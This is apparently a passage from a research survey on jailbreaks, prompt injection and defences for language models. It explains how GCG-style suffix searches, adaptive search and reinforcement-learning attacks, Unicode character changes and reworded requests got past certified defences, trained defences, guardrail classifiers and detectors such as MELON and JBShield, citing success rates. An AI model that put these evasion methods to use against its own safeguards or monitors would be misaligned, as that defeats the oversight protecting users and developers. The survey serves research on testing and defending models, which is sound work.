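where s is the chance that the random changes hit at least k characters of the suffix in one copy. If s is 0.8 and there are 11 copies, the attack fails in most of them with probability 98.8%.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the attacker's suffix is k-unstable. That depends on how the chat model responds to the suffix, and an attacker can look for suffixes that still work after a few typos. The guarantees for synonyms, masking and deletion, by contrast, hold for every text in a stated set, and anyone can check whether a text belongs to it.

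*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that this assumption does not match how attacks behave. It replaces "always fails" with a weaker condition, under which a suffix with k changed characters still succeeds with a probability of up to ε. If ε is 0.4 in the example above, then in the worst case, where copies with fewer than k changes never stop the attack, each copy stops it with a probability of only 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The chance that most of the 11 copies stop it falls from 98.8% to about 45%. When this per-copy probability is below one half, adding more copies helps the attacker.

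The newer certificate takes its values from the measured success rates of known attacks. This makes it more realistic for those attacks, but a different attack may have a higher ε. The paper warns that the fitted values may not generalise and that the assumption needs to be validated for other attacks and models. Its experiments used only models with about seven billion parameters, which is small for a chat model.

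Jailbreaks written in ordinary language are harder for both certificates to cover. A chat model can usually still follow a role-play story after 5% of its letters are changed, and neither proof limits such a jailbreak unless misspellings stop it from working.

### What carries over to jailbreaks

The mathematics of the older guarantees applies to chat models without difficulty. Kumar and colleagues and SmoothLLM both reused the idea of classifying many altered versions of an input. However, the proofs for chat models cover a different share of an attacker's possible changes to the input.

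| Guarantee | Changes it covers | A change it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds and random synonyms | Swaps from a known list | A synonym that isn't on the list |
| Random masking | A few replaced words | One inserted word |
| Random deletion | A few edits of any kind | A rewritten paragraph |
| Erase-and-check | Tokens added to an intact request | A reworded request |
| SmoothLLM | Suffixes that fail after a few character changes | A jailbreak that works despite typos |

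A jailbreaker can make any of the changes in the last column. Because jailbreaks have no limit on the inputs and no formal definition of success, Rando and colleagues see little hope of building principled defences against them. They consider random changes to the prompt, as in SmoothLLM, an ad hoc defence.

The difficulty of judging answers also affects the proofs, because a defence that votes on a chat model's answers must first decide which are harmful. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) points out that many defences of this type use a second language model to judge answers or paraphrase prompts, and that this model may need defending too. If an attacker can fool the judge, the mathematical guarantee for the vote no longer protects the chat model.

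Erase-and-check's guarantee is about the guardrail, so it doesn't depend on judging answers, but it inherits the guardrail's mistakes. With no attack at all, Llama 2 as the guardrail missed 8% of the AdvBench requests, and erase-and-check catches those only if the guardrail flags one of the shortened versions. DistilBERT's 100% comes from 120 requests on the same list that supplied its 400 training examples. If an attacker phrases the request in a way that the list doesn't contain, P is a different text, and the guarantee applies only if the guardrail also recognises the new wording. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the harmful request for future work.

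A narrow guarantee is still useful despite these limits. Without erase-and-check, a suffix of only 12 tokens reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero. Erase-and-check ensures that no suffix within the length limit can hide a request that the guardrail recognises, even if the suffix comes from a future search method. An attacker would have to try something else, such as rewording the request so that the guardrail misses it but the chat model still gives a useful answer, and that may take more work than running a program. The guarantee also makes the guardrail easier to evaluate, because the developer can test how well it recognises plain requests instead of testing it against every possible suffix.

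The length limit can be removed by running more checks. For an input of 1,000 tokens, about 1,000 checks would cover a suffix of any length, provided the request is intact at the start. About 500,000 checks, one for every unbroken stretch of the input, would cover any prompt that contains the request word for word, even in the middle of a long story. Few services could run that many checks on every prompt, and false alarms would be a serious problem, since a news report or a novel may quote a threat or a criminal's instructions. Even with all these checks, an attacker could escape the guarantee by rewording the request.

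## Defences tested again by stronger attackers

Most defences have no proof of robustness, so the evidence for them is that the attacks tried against them failed. When researchers later attacked the same defences with better methods, they usually succeeded far more often than the developers had reported, first against classifiers and then against chat models.

### Training classifiers on attacks

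Ebrahimi and colleagues tried three kinds of adversarial training on their news classifier and then attacked each version with HotFlip.

| Added to the training data | Errors on clean text | HotFlip's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random letter changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Noise in the numbers that represent the letters | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip's letter changes | 7.65% | 69.32% |

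Training on random changes gave almost no protection. Training on HotFlip's changes gave the most and also reduced errors on clean text, yet the attack still succeeded more than two thirds of the time. Ebrahimi and colleagues explain that they tested with a stronger attack than they had trained with. To save time in training, they computed gradients once per text and made all the flips together, instead of running the full beam search they used at test time.

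The TextFooler paper reports a smaller gain. The researchers attacked BERT on its training reviews, added the texts that fooled it to the training data, and retrained it from scratch. When they attacked the retrained model, accuracy on short film reviews rose from 11.5% to 18.7%, and the share of words TextFooler changed rose from 16.7% to 21.0%.

Ideally, adversarial training would minimise the average over all training texts of

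max L(f(x′), y), taken over every x′ in B(x),

where L is the loss and B(x) is the perturbation set. In practice, the training attack finds a version with a high loss but seldom the one with the highest. Suppose it finds a version with a loss of 2 and misses another with a loss of 5. Training lowers the first loss and may leave the second unchanged, so a better search at test time can still find it. Training once on a fixed set of attacks adds another problem. The retrained model has different weaknesses from the old one, and the attacks in the training data target the old one.

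Ivgi and Berant (2021) measured both effects with synonym attacks in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*. They first built a stronger search, called BFF. In their illustration, one replacement lowers the probability of the correct label to 0.60 and another lowers it only to 0.65. A greedy search continues from the first replacement and fails, because only the second leads to versions that fool the classifier. BFF keeps the options it has passed over and can go back to them.

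They then compared attacking the model once, before retraining, with attacking the current model at every training step. In the table, accuracy under attack is the share of IMDB reviews that BERT still labeled correctly after attacks by both BFF and TextFooler, which could change at most 10% of the words.

| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
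| Ordinary | 93.4% | 41.2% | 1× |
| TextFooler, once | 93.4% | 49.0% | 56× |
| BFF, once | 93.7% | 54.3% | 60× |
| Eight random versions of each review | 93.8% | 60.9% | 8× |
| Noise in the word representations | 93.9% | 62.5% | 1.8× |
| TextFooler, every step | 93.8% | 67.4% | 58× |
| BFF, every step | 94.2% | 78.9% | 271× |

With the same search, attacking at every step raised accuracy under attack from 54.3% to 78.9%. The quality of the search also mattered, since TextFooler reached only 67.4%. Random versions of the reviews did better than either one-off attack, which suggests that a single attacked version of each review covers too little of the perturbation set. They also helped much more than random letters had against HotFlip, probably because each word had only a few permitted synonyms.

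Testing only with the attack used in training would have been misleading. One-off training on TextFooler's attacks raised accuracy from 70.2% to 77.5% against TextFooler, but only from 49.9% to 52.5% against BFF. Training on BFF at every step did protect against a genetic attack not used in training, with 81.9% accuracy compared with 54.1%. However, the genetic attack drew on the same synonyms, and Ivgi and Berant leave open whether the protection extends to other kinds of change.

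### Designing the attack for the defence

Researchers working on image classifiers had already seen many defences fail in this way. Drawing on that experience, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says that developers who have finished a defence should design and build an attack that could defeat it. Running existing attacks with their usual settings isn't enough, because other researchers tuned those attacks against other defences.

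Security depends on the worst input, which ordinary testing rarely finds. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a test with a million random inputs has less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random.

The guide also adopts Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep a secret, such as a random number, if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by sending queries. The method itself doesn't qualify because it will probably leak or be guessed.

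Some of the guide's checks are meant to catch attacks that fail even though the model can still be fooled. This can happen when a defence makes the gradients useless without removing the inputs that fool the model, a problem known as gradient masking. If an attack that doesn't use gradients beats one that does, the gradient-based attack isn't working properly. A larger budget should never make an attack less successful, and an attacker who may change an image without limit should always succeed. The guide warns that a useless defence could still pass every check on its list.

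Attackers also have an obligation to stay within the threat model that a defence states. An early test of a language-model defence shows why this matters. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) looked for a way around erase-and-check, whose guarantee assumes that the harmful request appears intact in the prompt. They first tried using an optimised string without the request, which proved difficult. They then replaced the harmful words in one request with vague ones and searched for a string that would make the chat model begin the original harmful answer. The guardrail flagged neither the new wording nor the string, and the chat model began the answer.

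The work took less than a day, and Schwinn and colleagues say it was not a complete evaluation. The paper prints only the opening of the answer, so it doesn't establish that the rest would have been useful. The guarantee never covered reworded requests, so by the 2019 rule they did not break the certified claim, although they conclude that they did. They did show that the guarantee's threat model left out something an attacker could easily do, which may matter just as much to a developer choosing a defence.

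### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, carried out the largest test of this kind in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They observed that developers of defences for chat models usually tested them on fixed lists of old attacks, or with general attack programs that were not adapted to the defence. They considered this worse than the practice in classifier research ten years earlier.

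They chose twelve defences and attacked each with the methods they thought most likely to work:

- A gradient attack, used only against one defence, ran GCG, a program that searches for suffixes much as HotFlip searches for letters.
- A reinforcement-learning attack used a language model without safety training. It proposed a text, received the target's answer and a score, and tried again for five rounds. Training then made the more successful proposals more likely. The model also received the methods section of the paper that described the defence.
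- A search attack kept a collection of promising texts and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new versions of them. A second model scored each result from 1 to 10, and the search could query the target up to 800 times.
- More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the target's actions and revise their texts.

Only two of the twelve tests covered jailbreaks, and both used HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The other ten covered prompt injection, mostly in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an AI agent handles emails, calendars and files. The table gives the best automated result reported for each defence in the main comparison. The AgentDojo figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except those for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model, and MELON, which ran on Llama 3.3 70B.

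| Family | Defence | Threat | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Prompt injection | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt injection | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Jailbreak | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreak | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Prompt injection | 100% |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | Prompt injection | 90% |
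| Filtering | PromptGuard | Prompt injection | 94% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | Prompt injection | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Prompt injection | 95% |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues checked all the successful attacks by hand, because the reinforcement-learning attack had sometimes scored well without achieving its goal.

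The prompting defences add or repeat instructions. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the third-party text so that the model still follows it. The successful attacks presented the malicious task as a step needed to complete the user's request, so repeating the request didn't help. RPO optimises a protective prompt against known jailbreaks, but new jailbreaks got past it.

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign train the model on attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues connect the failure of these defences to earlier results on image classifiers. There, training gave lasting protection only if developers kept generating new attacks as the model trained, and only against the kinds of change those attacks used. Ivgi and Berant had found much the same for synonym substitutions.

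The filters are classifiers, mostly small ones based on BERT. The attacks that got past them often looked like ordinary office notes, which a filter can't block without also blocking real ones. PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% without a defence to 39%. Protect AI's filter lowered that share by the same amount and stopped far fewer attacks.

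The last family of defences depends on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure to repeat it as a sign of attack. The successful attacks redefined the task without interfering with the key. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the second run, and 95% of the time when the attacker had the details and could look for texts that affected only the first run.

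The choice of model also made a large difference. AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, while the search attack succeeded 75% of the time. A developer who tested a new defence on this model with the fixed attack would have measured a 0% success rate and might have credited the defence. Under the search attack, Spotlighting reduced the rate from 75% to 47% and PIGuard to 49%, but PromptGuard left it at 75%. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would raise these rates too.

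The search attack can be compared with human participants on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69% of them, and the participants together succeeded on all of them. This comparison favours the participants, since hundreds of people could each try their own approach while the search ran once. Three participants attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two succeeded on fewer than the search did.

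This study's evidence on jailbreaks is narrow, covering two defences and one set of requests. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) tested Circuit Breakers again, along with two other training methods, latent and continuous adversarial training. Both methods search during training for harmful changes to numbers inside the model instead of to the text. The new attack, IHO, trains a language model to write prompts, using only the target's answers and a judge's scores. The table shows the share of 60 harmful requests for which at least one of 512 attempts succeeded.

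| Llama 3 8B with | GCG | Best earlier attack | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 53% | 73% | 73% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0% | 32% | 62% |
| Circuit Breakers and a filter | Not applicable | 13% | 35% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10% | 22% | 55% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 2% | 42% | 57% |

Circuit Breakers reduce the attack success rate from 53% to 0% against GCG, but only from 73% to 62% against IHO. The training methods that searched for changes throughout training did only slightly better. Adding noise to the internal numbers had also protected the older classifiers less than training on strong attacks in real text.

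The IHO figures are probably too high. One of the researchers labeled a sample of the answers without knowing which attack had produced them, and found that automatic judges could overstate success rates by up to 213%. Correcting for this lowered IHO's estimated success rate, especially against Circuit Breakers, but IHO still succeeded much more often than the attack it was built on. The filter appears to have helped, since adding it to Circuit Breakers reduced IHO's success rate from 62% to 35%.

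### What an unlimited budget measures

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, and say that they did not study how hard this was. They gave the attackers plenty of computing power and, in some cases, access to the filter's confidence score. They argue that a defence offers no real security if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors. That is reasonable when the attacker is well funded, but most people who try to misuse a chat model don't have a cluster.

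The competition data show how different the two measures can be. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of participants' submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. If attempts were independent, someone making ten would have had a 69% chance (1 − 0.889¹⁰) of succeeding at least once without a defence, and about a 4% chance with MELON. A group making 500 attempts would still have had an 87% chance of beating MELON. The study counts this as a defeat for the defence, as it would be for a bank or a weapons laboratory. But where the concern is casual misuse, a drop from 69% to 4% over ten attempts would be a large improvement.

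Across the competition, the success rate per submission ranged from about zero to 43.7%. These rates are a poor measure of how well each defence worked, because participants varied greatly in skill and some may have sent the same text repeatedly. For four of six models, the rate was higher with Spotlighting than without it, but that probably doesn't mean Spotlighting helped attackers.

Tests of a single defence also leave out the other obstacles in a commercial service. Limbach and colleagues planned to attack OpenAI's models and had a research grant for such tests, but OpenAI suspended their account during early experiments. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

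They also left out defences such as CaMeL, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of their scenarios. In these designs, an agent fixes its plan before it reads any third-party text, so instructions hidden in that text can't add a step. But many useful tasks require the agent to decide what to do after reading. The idea also has no obvious equivalent for jailbreaks, where the harmful instruction comes from the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow.

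### Defences from 2026

Several developers have since included adaptive attacks in their tests. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes a detector that separates harmful from harmless prompts by the patterns they produce inside the model. Its developers changed GCG's objective in three ways so that harmful prompts would produce the same patterns as harmless ones. Against Llama 2, at most 19% of attempts both jailbroke the model and escaped detection, while adaptive attacks on earlier defences averaged 74%.

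*SelfGrader* (2026), another jailbreak detector, remained stable in its developers' tests against three attacks that rewrote prompts in response to its verdicts, and against a random search aimed at the detector itself. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reported more mixed results for a guard for AI agents. Its developers gave the attacker three rounds to adapt to the finished guard, the same number it had when there was no guard. The guard reduced the success rate from 43.3% to 8.3% for attacks on privacy and data flow, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% for attacks on the integrity of the agent's specifications.

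These are better tests than a list of old jailbreaks, but the people who built each defence also designed the attack on it. JBShield shows how that can go wrong. This detector looks inside the model for signs of two concepts, one for toxic content and one for jailbreaks. Its developers reported that adaptive attacks based on GCG never succeeded, but *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) notes that they did not describe the attack's objective in detail or release the code. In the new experiments, ordinary GCG also failed, and an attack that only weakened the model's tendency to refuse didn't reliably escape detection. The researchers then built an attack that also lowered both of JBShield's scores, and it evaded the detector.

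The 19% for the first detector is therefore best read as a result against three variants of GCG. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on chat models unreliable and recommend methods that work directly on text, such as their own search. Until an outside group tries those methods, it is too early to say that any of these defences has held.

### The dispute over progress

In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, the 2026 version of their position paper, Rando and colleagues argue that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. They are harder to define because "harmful" has no agreed meaning and there is no limit on the attacker's input.

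Finding attacks automatically is harder for language models than for image models. A program can't search directly for harmful answers, so it has to aim at a substitute, such as the probability that the answer will begin by agreeing to help. It also has to search through separate words instead of smoothly varying pixels. People still find many of the best jailbreaks by hand, so developers can't generate the strongest attacks automatically and train against them.

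If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, it can score almost perfectly while missing everything the judge misses. Another researcher may also be unable to repeat an experiment, because companies change their models without notice.

The paper sets out four opposing views. One is that the problems only look harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. Rando and colleagues concede this may be true, but want researchers to state in their papers whether they aim to expose a real danger or to advance the science. For advancing the science, they recommend narrow, well-defined problems.

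Others argue that jailbreaks should be easier to stop, partly because developers might be able to detect inside the model that a harmful answer is coming. Rando and colleagues reply that similar detectors for images looked promising until better attacks defeated them, and JBShield's history fits that pattern.

Others argue that several layers of protection can make failures rare enough even if no single layer is secure. Rando and colleagues agree that such systems have protected users, but they object that complicated and secret systems are hard for outsiders to test, and that secrecy has hidden serious flaws in other areas of security.

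Finally, some researchers point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept this for typical attacks but say that resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved. Results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini support a slightly more hopeful reading. Without any defence, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded 30% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and never against GPT-5 Mini. The search attack succeeded 100% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75% against GPT-5 Mini. GPT-5 Mini therefore lost most of its apparent safety under the stronger attack but kept some of its advantage. The title's "not making any progress" seems too strong, at least for prompt injection.

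Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, reach a similar diagnosis and say more about what to do. They propose, for example, testing whether an attack can make a model use particular slurs, which a program can check without a judge. They also suggest training a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. Researchers would then know that a successful input exists and could measure how close each attack comes to finding it. The jailbreak-tax experiments, which made models refuse harmless maths questions, took a similar approach. Schwinn and colleagues also call for public rankings, shared software and more work on open models, which companies can't change halfway through a study.

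One of the checks from 2019 was to run an attack on images without limits. Such an attack should always succeed, so a failure reveals a mistake in the test. Automated attacks on chat models often fail even without limits, and a researcher can't tell whether the model is robust or the search is poor. Knowing that a successful input exists would restore the check, because a failure would then show that the search is poor.

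The same paper predicted that outsiders would rarely re-test defences for chat models, because the work would take too much computing and effort. Outsiders had re-tested defences for image classifiers, where adaptive attacks defeated more than 50 published defences. Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve that October, but they had the resources of several large companies, so the concern remains for researchers without that backing. IHO may help, because its developers plan to release the attack for others to use.

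Schwinn and colleagues also give two reasons to doubt their own proposal to study simple problems. First, researchers who study only simple problems may overlook some weaknesses. Image classifiers that resisted small pixel changes could still fail when someone changed the colours, and people working by hand found that merely rephrasing a request could jailbreak most leading models, which the automated attacks had not revealed. Second, researchers might neglect defences that work on meaning. An image detector had to spot tiny changes in pixels, while a guardrail for a chat model can examine both the user's request and the model's answer. Schwinn and colleagues regard the early results from such filters as strong.

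## Old attack methods applied to chat models and their filters

By early 2023 researchers had many programs for fooling text classifiers, so they first tried running them on chat models. These attacks mostly failed, and automatic jailbreaks became reliable only after researchers redesigned the programs. The original programs did work against guardrails without modification.

### The first test, in June 2023

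Carlini and colleagues chose two of the strongest text attacks of the time, GBDA and ARCA. Both need the model's weights.

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) introduced GBDA to attack classifiers. For each position in the text, GBDA keeps a probability for every token in the vocabulary, such as 70% for "good" and 30% for "fine". It averages the vectors that represent those tokens, weighted by probability, and gives the model the result. Because the probabilities can change smoothly, the attack can follow the gradient in small steps. At the end of the search, it draws actual tokens from the probabilities and checks whether the resulting text fools the classifier. GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy on AG's News from 95.1% to 2.5%.

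ARCA comes from Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, and targets models that write text. It searches for a prompt x and an output o together, by maximising

φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x),

where φ scores how well the pair shows the behaviour the researcher is looking for, p(o | x) is the probability that the model continues x with o, and λ sets the balance. One behaviour might be an insulting answer to a harmless-looking prompt. ARCA changes one token at a time. It uses gradients to estimate the effect of every possible replacement, calculates the exact effect of the most promising ones, and keeps the best.

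In the 2023 test, the attacker could add 30 tokens to a harmless conversation to try to make the model produce a particular piece of toxic text. The tokens went before or after the user's question. The chat software then inserted its marker for the start of the answer, so the attacker never controlled the text immediately before the answer. The three targets were GPT-2, an older model that only continues text; LLaMA, which the paper treats as a chat model without safety training; and Vicuna, a version of LLaMA further trained to avoid harmful answers.

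| Model | ARCA, before the question | ARCA, after the question | GBDA, before the question | GBDA, after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

ARCA was apparently bad at controlling an answer when its tokens weren't close to it. When the tokens came before the question, ARCA succeeded only 2% of the time on LLaMA, which had no safety training. The gap between 8% on Vicuna and 61% on LLaMA therefore may not show that Vicuna's training is a good defence.

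### Puzzles with known solutions

Carlini and colleagues built puzzles with known solutions to distinguish a robust model from a poor search. They took openings from Wikipedia, placed up to a million different token sequences in front of each one, and recorded how GPT-2 continued. For example, GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", it is likely to close the bracket instead. For each puzzle, they picked a continuation with a probability of about one in a million, and the attacks had to find a sequence that produced it.

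| Tokens the attack could use | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

A million random guesses, each requiring one run of the model, would solve such a puzzle about 63% of the time. ARCA missed nearly nine solutions in ten when allowed as many tokens as the known solution, and more than two thirds when allowed ten times as many.

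Vicuna's low rates were therefore evidence about the attacks and little evidence about the model. The puzzles didn't show that Vicuna was vulnerable either, because they used GPT-2 and harmless target tokens. A brute-force search on larger models would have taken too much compute.

Stronger evidence of a weakness came from models that also accept pictures, two of which were built on Vicuna. Carlini and colleagues made these models produce the chosen toxic text every time by adjusting the pixels of an image. Some internal inputs could evidently make the language model give toxic answers, but nobody knew whether any typed text would produce such inputs. The researchers conjectured that a better text attack would succeed.

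### From HotFlip to GCG

The conjecture proved right within weeks, when Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) presented GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Two of the researchers had also worked on the June paper. GCG adds a suffix to a harmful request and improves it one token at a time. Nearly all of its parts came from earlier work.

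HotFlip's gradient estimate was the starting point. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used it to find a short sequence, called a trigger, that works on many inputs. Their search minimises

the average of L(ỹ, f(t; x)) over many texts x,

where t is the trigger, ỹ is the label the attacker wants and L is the loss on that label. A lower loss now means a better attack, whereas HotFlip tried to raise the loss on the correct label. The search averages the gradients over a batch of texts and uses them to choose new trigger tokens.

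One target was an inference model, which judges whether a second sentence follows from a first. Adding the word "nobody" to the start of the second sentence cut the model's accuracy from 89.49% to 0.03% on pairs where the second sentence had originally followed from the first. "Nobody" was the word most strongly associated with contradiction in the training data, and the model had learned that association as a shortcut. The model's new answers may not all be errors, because adding "nobody" can change what a sentence means.

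Wallace and colleagues also attacked GPT-2. They wrote thirty racist statements and searched for a trigger that made similar text likely. With a six-token trigger, 63 of 100 samples contained an explicitly racist statement. This was already close to an automatic jailbreak, except that GPT-2 had not been trained to refuse.

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used almost the same search to find out what language models know rather than to attack them. They added trigger tokens to a film review, had the model fill in a blank, and read the answer as a verdict on the film. Without any training for the task, RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, classified 91.4% of the reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt written by hand.

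AutoPrompt uses the gradient estimate to shortlist candidate tokens, then runs the model on each one. The estimate can be badly wrong for a change as large as replacing one token with another. Wallace and colleagues had also found that scoring several candidates greatly improved their results.

| Replacement | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.9 | +0.2 |
| B | −0.7 | −0.1 |
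| C | −0.5 | −0.6 |

A search that trusted the estimate would choose A and make the attack worse. Exact scoring of all three finds C.

GCG changed how candidate replacements are shortlisted. At each step, AutoPrompt picks one position in the trigger and tests replacements only there. If the best replacement for the third token would lower the loss by 0.1 and the best one for the seventh would lower it by 0.8, a step spent on the third token gains at most 0.1, however many candidates AutoPrompt tests. GCG makes a shortlist for every position, draws a random sample from all of them, computes the exact loss for each sampled candidate and keeps the best. With the same number of model runs, GCG tests fewer candidates per position but is much less likely to waste a step on a position where no replacement helps.

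The objective matters as much as the search. GCG tries to make the model begin by agreeing to the request, and minimises

−log p(agreeing opening | request and suffix).

GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to open its reply by agreeing, because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. The opening has to restate the request as well as say "sure", since a suffix that told the model to forget the question and tell a joke would also make "sure" more likely. To find a universal suffix, GCG sums the losses for several requests, adding each new request only once the suffix works on the earlier ones.

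### Better search or an easier goal?

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with three older methods on Vicuna and Llama 2, a chat model from Meta. Each method had 500 steps to choose 20 tokens. One of the older methods, PEZ, adjusts the numbers that represent tokens and repeatedly rounds them to the nearest real tokens. One task required the model to output an exact harmful string, 16 tokens long on average, and the other required it to make a reasonable attempt to fulfill a harmful request.

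| Method | Vicuna, exact string | Vicuna, harmful request | Llama 2, exact string | Llama 2, harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 3% | 45% |
| GCG | 88% | 99% | 57% | 56% |

GCG succeeded on 88% of the exact strings and AutoPrompt on 25%, a gap due to GCG's better search. For harmful requests to Vicuna, though, the better search made little difference. AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, reached 95% once it had GCG's objective. GCG again did much better when one suffix had to work on many requests to Llama 2. On 100 requests not used in the search, GCG's suffix succeeded 84% of the time and AutoPrompt's 35%.

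The goal had also become easier since June. Carlini and colleagues had tried to make the model produce toxic text in a harmless conversation, where it had no reason to. In GCG's second task, the user asks for the harmful content, so the suffix only has to get the model to agree instead of refusing. The rise from 8% to 99% on Vicuna therefore reflects a different task as well as a better attack. The comparison also leaves out ARCA. Zou and colleagues thought that combining ARCA's more careful estimates with GCG's search over all positions would probably work even better.

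They also asked why nobody had done this sooner, given how little was new. They answered that earlier researchers focused on classifiers, where gibberish proves little because it may have no correct label. Gibberish is a legitimate attack against a chat model, and allowing it also made the search easier.

### Old attacks on guardrails

Many guardrails are small text classifiers, the kind of model the old attacks were designed for, so the attacks could be applied to them without redesign. *Overflip* (2026) reports that commercial services widely use small, fast classifiers.

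Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, tested six guardrails, including products from Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. They applied twelve fixed character changes, most of which use unusual Unicode characters, to 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks. They also altered these prompts with eight search attacks run through TextAttack, including TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack, BAE, TextBugger and DeepWordBug. An attack succeeded if the guardrail classified the altered prompt as harmless.

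For each kind of prompt, the next table gives the share that got past a guardrail, averaged across five guardrails, with the lowest and highest averages for a single guardrail in brackets.

| Prompts | Unaltered | Fixed character changes | TextAttack's search attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections | 24% (0–62%) | 66% (20–88%) | 49% (3–95%) |
| Jailbreaks | 5% (0–13%) | 70% (51–92%) | 30% (13–65%) |

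The first column matters because the success rates include prompts that a guardrail would have missed without any attack. The guardrail with the 95% rate had already missed 62% of the unaltered prompt injections. Another missed 10% of the unaltered jailbreaks and 13% after the search attacks, so the attacks added only three percentage points.

Fixed changes can alter nearly every character in a prompt, while attacks that search for weak points try to change only a few words, which may explain why the fixed changes did better. Hackett and colleagues suggest that changing so few words also made the search attacks less effective on jailbreaks, where each word counts for less because the prompts are longer.

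Hackett and colleagues partly checked whether the altered prompts still worked on a chat model, but say that this needs more rigorous measurement. In one of their examples, BERT-Attack changed a request for "sensitive information" about a patient into a request for "specific information". The guardrail let it through, but the new request is also less clearly harmful. Human readers had found the same problem in synonym attacks on film reviews. However, Nasr and colleagues found that a single text could both get past a detector and take control of the model behind it.

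Developers can fix some of these weaknesses. The success rate of character changes on prompt injections fell from 77% to 20% between the first and second versions of one guardrail in the test.

### Whether larger guardrails help

Two of the guardrails in that test have 86 million and 184 million parameters. Many newer ones are language models with half a billion to 15 billion parameters that answer by writing "safe" or "unsafe". They were trained on much more text, so they might cope better with altered prompts.

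In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) compared guardrail models on Russian requests. They altered the requests in eight ways, such as using random capitals, inserting symbols and typing with the wrong keyboard layout. The researchers make a competing guardrail and used their own test set.

| Guardrail | Parameters | Harmful requests missed, unaltered | Harmful requests missed, altered | Harmless requests flagged, altered |
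|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 14% | 21% | 12% |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 9% | 18% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 8% | 15% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 billion | 12% | 31% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 10% | 21% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 32% | 27% | 13% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 43% | 38% | 8% |

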